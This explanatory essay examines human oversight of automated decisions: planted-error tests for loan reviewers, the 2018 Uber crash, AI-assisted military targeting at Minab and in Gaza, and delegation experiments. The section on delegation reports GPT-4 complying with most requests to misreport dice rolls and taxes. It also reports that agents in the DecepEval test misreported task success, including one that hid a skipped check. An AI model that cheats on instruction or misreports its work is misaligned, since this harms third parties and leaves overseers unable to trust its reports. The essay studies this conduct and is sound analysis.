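The first and third reviewers have the same override rate, but the first helps and the third does worse than no review. A minimum override rate would reward both equally, and might lead the second reviewer to act like the third.

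A regulator could use planted errors to distinguish reviewers who read the files from those who overturn recommendations at random or accept them all. It could add 80 fictional loan files to the reviewers' ordinary work. In 40, the AI's recommendation would be wrong in a way that the file reveals, such as counting a repaid debt. In the other 40 it would be right, so that a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would not get a perfect score. The reviewer who reads the files should correct about 18 of the 40 errors, the one who overturns at random about two, and the one who accepts everything none. The test would still be imprecise for any one reviewer, since someone who corrects 18 of 40 could have a true correction rate from about 30 to 60 per cent.

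The planted errors should include decisions that are too harsh and decisions that are too lenient, since the Greek teachers treated harsh and lenient marks differently. They should also be as subtle as real errors, which is difficult because nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of. If the AI is very reliable, the test itself may make reviewers more alert. For example, adding ten errors to 1,000 decisions that normally contain one makes errors eleven times as common, so reviewers may catch a larger share of them than usual. Telling staff when the test will happen would have a similar effect.

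Planting single errors would also fail to detect the kind of bias in the Joint Research Centre experiment, where no individual choice was clearly wrong. To detect it, a regulator could submit several hundred pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender. Suppose the AI recommends 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women, and the reviewers approve 59 and 51 per cent. The reviewers have removed only two percentage points of a ten-point gap, even if they can give a sensible reason for every decision.

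Organisations are unlikely to test human oversight unless they have to, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for making such tests compulsory. It cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice. Employers therefore can't assume that reviewers will get better with experience.

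The most direct test of human review would be to assign real cases at random to the AI alone or to the AI with a reviewer, and compare the results. But a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it would see only some of the reviewers' mistakes. Article 22 might also prevent the bank from letting the AI decide alone, even for a test.

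## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash and the question of responsibility

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver overseeing the car had missed an error. Investigators could establish in detail what the software and the driver did because they had the car's sensor data, the driver's phone records and video from inside the car. In other settings, such a failure of oversight can go unnoticed; a bank, for example, may never learn that a loan officer missed an error in an applicant's file.

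### What the software detected

The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software, which controlled the steering, speed and braking. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over if something went wrong. It was nearly 10 pm, the street lights were on, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this sequence:

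| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Treated her as stationary or as driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as riding along the next lane |
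| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

Software has to compare an object's position at different times to detect movement. Uber's software discarded the earlier positions whenever it reclassified an object, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no known movement. Its designers also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to look out for them.

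Uber had also restricted the car's emergency braking. When preventing a collision would take very hard braking, the software waited one second before acting. Uber intended the delay to avoid violent stops for false alarms and to let the driver take over, but the software didn't alert the driver during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car only slowed gently, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

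Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were off, because Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre re-enacted the crash with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed considerably before hitting it.

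### What the driver was doing

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it, after the car had travelled roughly 100 metres. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the software, but its records showed no activity at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

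The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* says that, according to the NTSB, Vasquez had less than a second to react, but she had so little time only because she had been looking down. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. By the NTSB's estimate, the driver needed to be watching already but did not need to respond instantly.

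Vasquez did respond to alarms. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, while Volvo's disabled system would have warned her about 2.5 seconds before. Her failure was therefore mainly an error of omission.

### How Uber staffed and monitored the job

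Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, who recorded events on a tablet, and said this let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

Removing a layer of protection can greatly increase the risk. If a driver and a colleague each look away a third of the time, independently, both are looking away about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a driver alone. If the car also has an automatic brake that fails to prevent 15 per cent of collisions, all three fail together less than 2 per cent of the time. Real failures are not fully independent, since two colleagues can distract each other, but a colleague can also remind a driver to put the phone away.

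Uber banned phone use at the wheel and filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others, so it knew that some drivers used their phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017.

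The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the inadequate monitoring that often develops when a system seldom fails. That matches Bainbridge's warning that people monitor reliable machines badly. But Vasquez's phone was already streaming when the trip began, so attention fading after a long, dull watch does not fully explain her distraction.

One crash can't show whether the car and driver together were generally safer than a person driving alone. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving autonomously, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Those numbers don't include crashes that drivers prevented. But in Tempe, an ordinary Volvo with standard safety features would probably have done better than Uber's software and its distracted safety driver.

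### Causes and charges

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and inadequate measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

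This ranking can make the driver's failure look more decisive than it was. The crash would probably not have happened if either Vasquez had been watching or Volvo's braking system had been on. When Uber simulated the crash with software it had improved by September 2018, the car braked in time. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), Yavapai's chief prosecutor, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Maricopa prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised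 probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

### Was there a responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to do either, in which case blaming them would be unfair.

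Someone can be at fault for not guarding against a familiar kind of failure, even if they could not predict when it would happen. Uber could not have predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications in the Tempe crash, but it expected experimental software to make mistakes and knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. The case would be different if a delivery robot passed thorough tests, then learned from its own trips to take a short cut that injured a child. If nobody could have expected it to learn this, there may be no one to blame.

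Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish several problems in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The crash involved some of them much more than others:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody fairly deserves blame or punishment. There was little sign of one in Tempe, since both Vasquez and Uber's managers had neglected precautions within their control.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own part in what a system did. Here, the records made it possible to explain most of what happened, although Vasquez and the investigators disagreed about what she was doing.
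- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get a proper explanation from those who exercise power over them. Arizona had let Uber test its cars without first reviewing a safety plan, and Polk's letter did not explain why the company would face no charges.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. This was probably the most serious gap in Tempe, because Uber had cameras that could show drivers using their phones but rarely looked at the recordings.

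These distinctions help because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Convicting Vasquez settled part of the question of blame, but did not give the public an explanation of why prosecutors did not charge Uber.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly protect the system's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to control.

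Vasquez fits this description only in part. She could not change the software, restore Volvo's braking or hire a second person. But she could brake or steer at any moment, and she could have put her phone away, so she was not blameless. The description better fits how the law divided the blame, since she received the only criminal conviction even though Uber's decisions had removed several other protections.

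A more careful driver could have been blamed for a similar crash with much less justification. Uber's drivers sometimes had to look away from the road to record an event on the tablet. If the software had misclassified a pedestrian while a driver was doing this for a few seconds, the driver would have been following instructions, but video of them looking down before a fatal crash might have persuaded a jury that they were careless.

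### Duty, negligence and product liability

There is a good case for holding drivers like Vasquez responsible. Uber gave her three weeks' training, prohibited phone use and paid her to watch the road. According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." If accepting a safety job created no duty, companies could put anyone in the seat and nobody would have to pay attention.

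Existing law may also be able to hold the company liable. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and an employer is often liable for its employees' negligence at work. A victim's family can therefore seek compensation without identifying the engineer who made each mistake. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a dangerous design, and the test is often whether a safer design was practicable. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These changes showed that a safer design was practicable by the time testing resumed nine months later.

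On this view, lawyers can handle such crashes without a new theory of responsibility. That is largely convincing for compensation in the Tempe crash, but because Uber settled, no court decided how much of the fault was the company's. A driver's duty also depends on whether the job is reasonable. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at watching for an automated system's failures. An employer who knows this and still relies on one unsupported person should bear part of the blame, even if that person agreed to the job and did it badly.

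### Blame afterwards and behaviour beforehand

Blaming the right people after a crash helps prevent the next one only if those involved expect to be blamed and change what they do. Vasquez could be fired for using her phone, but there were so few checks that she had little reason to expect anyone would catch her.

Sharing a task can also weaken people's sense of duty before anything goes wrong. Diffusion of responsibility means that each party to a shared action feels or bears less responsibility than it would alone. A driver may rely on the software to brake while the engineers rely on the driver, and a regulator may assume the company has checked both. The Tempe evidence shows that Uber relied on its drivers in this way, but not how responsible anyone felt.

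Uber's later changes did more to influence behaviour in advance. The company put a second person back in the car, limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, and installed a camera system that chimes and alerts a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. The driver can then correct the mistake before anyone gets hurt.

### Cheating through a machine

People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with dice. In their first study, 597 people saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six instead of a one earned an extra five cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a simple program:

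| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing honest or dishonest examples to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from it without having to spell it out. For example, a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program, without writing an explicit instruction to lie such as "if the die shows one, report six".

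The 15 per cent figure exaggerates the contrast. The researchers counted only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings as honest, so about 14 per cent of people choosing at random would have counted as honest. But random choice doesn't explain the whole result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who used the dial dishonestly cheated to the fullest extent. That is at least 28 per cent of everyone who used it, twice the share expected by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

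Delegating to people can have similar effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which participants tended to choose human agents who would donate the least on their behalf. But the paper itself reports that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. So delegation doesn't always make people more selfish, and its effect probably depends on what they stand to gain and how they give their instructions.

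### When the agent does as it is told

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more cheating from the AI than from the human. But when people asked for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and human agents complied 42 per cent of the time, even though the human agents earned a bonus for following instructions.

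The researchers found the same pattern when participants had to report their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26 per cent of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61 per cent. In this task, participants also asked the AI to cheat slightly more, intending it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, compared with 85.0 per cent for a human agent.

In the dice task, 55 of the 390 people asked the AI for full cheating, or about 140 per 1,000. Human agents would carry out about 60 of those 140 requests, and GPT-4 would carry out about 130. Replacing human agents with AI could therefore more than double full cheating, even if nobody became more willing to ask for it.

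Safeguards reduced compliance, but general reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the four language models tested. An explicit ban on misreporting the dice, placed at the end of the user's request, worked best. Such bans are hard to use on a large scale because someone has to anticipate each kind of cheating and write a rule against it.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but the problem has not disappeared. In *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, agents deceived more often on all three types of task when instructions pushed them to report success. In one cybersecurity case, the agent recognised that it had not completed a required independent check but still misreported the state of the work. The test did not repeat the dice or tax tasks, so it can't show whether newer models comply with requests to cheat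 as often as GPT-4 did.

### Why human involvement may not supply alignment

The argument that people keep a team aligned holds only if those people have acceptable aims. The dice experiments suggest that whether they do depends partly on how they give the AI instructions. Putting a generally honest person in charge of an AI is therefore not enough to ensure that it receives honest instructions.

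Organisations have also relied on employees who refuse bad orders. A manager who wants to mislead customers may need a salesperson to lie, an accountant to hide the proceeds and a lawyer to approve the contract, and any of them might object. If AI agents do those jobs and comply more readily, the manager remains in control but fewer people could stop the scheme. More human control over the AI would make this problem worse unless someone else could challenge the manager.

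These were small-stakes experiments with anonymous participants, who could gain at most 25 cents by cheating in the dice task. A manager could gain far more from fraud, but could also lose a career or go to prison. The results are better evidence that the way people give instructions affects their honesty than of how often real managers would cheat.

Companies could respond by making people state what an agent may and may not do. Instead of telling it to "maximise debt recovery", a lender could specify which customers it may contact, what it may say and when it must stop. A manager who wanted the agent to threaten people would then have to write that down, which might deter the manager from asking. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. If the agent did threaten someone, investigators could use the instructions to find out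 who had asked for it, instead of blaming only the employee who was supervising the agent.

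## Military targeting with a human approving the strikes

Uber's safety driver needed to start braking within a few seconds. The crew of a Patriot, an American missile battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles, may have about a minute to decide whether to fire. Officers planning a strike on a building can have days. People have attacked the wrong target in both military situations, so extra time helps only if someone uses it to check the target.

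### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the board of inquiry report *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004), the battery's software classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar, based on its flight path. The battery signalled the plane's identification equipment but got no reply, probably because the equipment had lost power. The soldiers had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and their equipment for communicating with headquarters had not yet arrived.

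Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the Patriot batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas the Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software recognised every missile but mistook one sortie in 2,000 for a missile, it would raise about 20 false alarms and nine true ones. An operator who trusted every alarm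 would then be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible. The automation had to stay because people can't intercept a ballistic missile unaided. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles. But in the two fatal cases involving friendly aircraft, human supervision did not stop the machine's mistakes from causing deaths.

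### What Maven does

The American military's main targeting software in the 2026 war on Iran was the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. The military now uses the system at most stages between detecting a target and striking it:

1. Maven brings together satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports.
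2. Algorithms mark possible targets, and the system suggests which to strike first.
3. The system helps staff to choose weapons and plan details such as fuel.
4. A person approves the target, and the order goes to the unit that will attack it.

Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The military used Anthropic's Claude within Maven to scan and summarise documents. Palantir's representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, that parts of the process can be automated to the point where a person only approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon.

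The speed has clear military value. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites a general who said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The faster delivery made the crews safer from Iranian threats.

Evidence on accuracy is less favourable. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. A person reviewing Maven's answers could easily improve on 60 per cent. To beat analysts working alone, the reviewer would have to correct more than 60 per cent of Maven's errors, even if they introduced no new ones. The software has probably improved since,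 but the Pentagon has published no accuracy figure for analysts and Maven together, so the team's known advantage is its speed.

Correctly detecting an object also doesn't establish that it is a legitimate target. During the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. People had to judge who was in it, and the ground commander called in an attack (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review.

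### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

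The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to the legal journal Just Security, it was fenced off from the base, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed the changes, but people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building a military target when they reached Central Command, which ran the war. The Decoder, summarising an investigation in the LA Times, reports that an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site was a school, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database.

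The most serious claim is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and approved the strikes. Cohen attributes this to anonymous sources in the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

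Accounts of AI's part conflict:

- Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the people who compiled the target list were to blame. The base had probably been on that list for years, and AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images or finding the school online.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision.
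- Press reports cited by O'Connor, which draw on US officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web reported these remarks in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). An earlier New York Times report, reprinted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, stated that Claude does not directly create targets.

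Some of these accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because the old database listed it. The software would then have passed on a human error, and may have made the old record look more recent than it was. The evidence that the records were outdated is strong, since several reports agree and satellite images support them. There is much weaker evidence that anyone trusted Maven too much, because nobody has published what the reviewers saw on their screens.

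If CNN's sources are right, people went ahead despite a database warning that its information might be wrong, so automation bias doesn't explain the central failure. They had the power to stop the strike and knew enough to ask for a new image, both conditions for effective oversight, but they put speed first. The Pentagon had also weakened a separate safeguard. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90 per cent the teams that help commanders confirm that targets are military and list sites, such as schools, that they must not strike.

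Nobody outside the military can yet check these explanations against the official findings. Within a week of the strike, an initial assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. An officer from outside Central Command then investigated and submitted a report in April. In July, a US official told CNN that the command needed to examine the events further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CNN's sources said the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, although the official said the investigation was meant to replace that review.

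Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the elections of 3 November (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 26 November, so the public didn't know who had approved the target or whether anyone would be disciplined.

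### How many minutes of review the pace allowed

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". How small depends on how many people do the reviewing. Suppose that *n* people are on duty at every moment of the day, do nothing but review, and divide 1,000 targets equally. They have 1,440*n* minutes in 24 hours, or 1.44*n* minutes for each target. If three people must each examine every target, such as an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, each has a third as long:

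| Reviewers on duty at any time | Minutes per target, one reviewer each | Minutes per reviewer, three reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 14 | 5 |
| 50 | 72 | 24 |
| 100 | 144 | 48 |

A single commander who had to approve every target that day would have had 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. In that time, the commander could only have checked whether other people had done their work.

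But analysts can begin reviewing a fixed site long before the attack. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally check such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If comparing old and new satellite images and searching for the site online took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. About 21 analysts could do that if each worked two 12-hour shifts. The whole campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, which 15 analysts could have reviewed in one 12-hour shift each.

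Half an hour is too short for a full assessment of a target, and some sites would have needed new images first. Targets that move, or that forces find during the fighting, allow less time. But Minab was a fixed site whose appearance had changed about ten years earlier. A military that could plan 1,000 strikes for one day could have assigned 21 people to check the targets for schools, so the pace alone doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake.

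A faster campaign also needs better checking to keep the number of mistakes constant. If one target in 200 is wrong, a list of 13,000 contains 65 mistakes, and reviewers who correct 80 per cent of them leave 13. If software doubles the number of targets at the same error rate, reviewers must correct 90 per cent of the mistakes to leave 13. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the campaign achieved more than twice as many strikes a day as earlier conflicts of its scale, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*.

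### Israel's Lavender system

In Gaza, Israel reportedly used AI to pick out people as targets. For *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that rated how likely residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that at one point early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

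According to the officers, the army approved the wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system right about 90 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people marked wrongly. The officers said the errors included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This is a nominal check, because even if the officer carried it out perfectly, it would catch only the errors in which the person was a woman.

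Reviewing 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would have taken 18,500 hours, or less than five weeks for a hundred analysts. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so it could have used fewer analysts. As at Minab, the review was short largely because of decisions about staffing and priorities.

The Israeli army rejected this account, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and army rules. Both sides accept that a person approved the strikes but disagree about what checks that person made first, and outsiders can't settle this without the army's records of individual decisions. The six officers'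 matching accounts are substantial evidence that cursory checks took place, but they can't establish how common such checks were across the army.

### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment

Real targeting records are secret, so researchers study trust in military AI with simulated tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could see advice from a human analyst or an AI, described as more or less competent, and change their answer. This showed who switched towards the AI's answer and who ignored it.

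People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The difficulty of the task and how the adviser's competence was described also affected whether people switched their answers.

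If the same is true of soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could make an officer who used to distrust the software rely on it too much. But the researchers did not assign experience at random. People who know a lot about AI differ from others in education and work, so the experiment can't show that training an officer would change their reliance on AI in the same way. The participants were also members of the public, and no one died when they misidentified a plane. The fatal Patriot engagements show that soldiers can follow a faulty system even when lives are at risk, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

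### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the United States said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that more manual control is not always better. A Patriot battery facing dozens of missiles, for example, may protect more people if it fires automatically. The directive also governs the design of weapons, while Maven recommends targets to people, who then choose a weapon. A strike can therefore comply with the directive even if the people approving it barely looked at the evidence.

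China has also proposed only a narrow ban. Its 2022 paper for the same talks proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as having all of five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and any weapon that a person could still stop would fall outside the definition.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports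 that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The clearest written commitment is narrower and dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Even a written version of Bessent's promise would have changed little in Minab or Gaza, because by most accounts people were involved in the strikes in both places. It would prohibit attacks with no human involvement, without specifying how long a person must review a target, what information they must see or who is accountable for a mistake.

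### Whether human approval is a good safeguard

There are serious arguments for keeping human approval. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. The second judgement has no correct answer that software could learn from past cases, and leaving it to a system that bears no consequences seems wrong. Courts can also punish a commander, but not a program. A person who hesitates can prevent a false alarm from starting a war, which matters most with nuclear weapons.

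The case against relying on human approval is that it can satisfy everyone while preventing very little. It may also make the person who approves a strike a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for records that others failed to update. An officer who has to judge target after target may develop approval fatigue. People can also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's automated system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

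Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk "isn't from whether a human or a machine make decisions" but from whether anyone checks the results. Militaries that don't assess the effects of strikes can't tell whether their tools make things better or worse. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, calls for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

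These proposals would keep human approval and make it more useful. Targeting software could show the date of the newest image beside each target and compare the site with public maps, as some experts suggested after Minab. AI would then check the human-made list, and people would decide what to do about any discrepancies. The software could also hold back any target with out-of-date intelligence until an analyst had examined a recent image and signed for it.

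Commanders would want to be able to override such a block in an emergency. They could keep that power if the system recorded who made each override and why, and sent the record to someone outside the chain of command. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings before the Minab strike were easy to bypass. A block would have forced someone either to look at a new picture, in which the playgrounds were visible, or to override the block under their own name.
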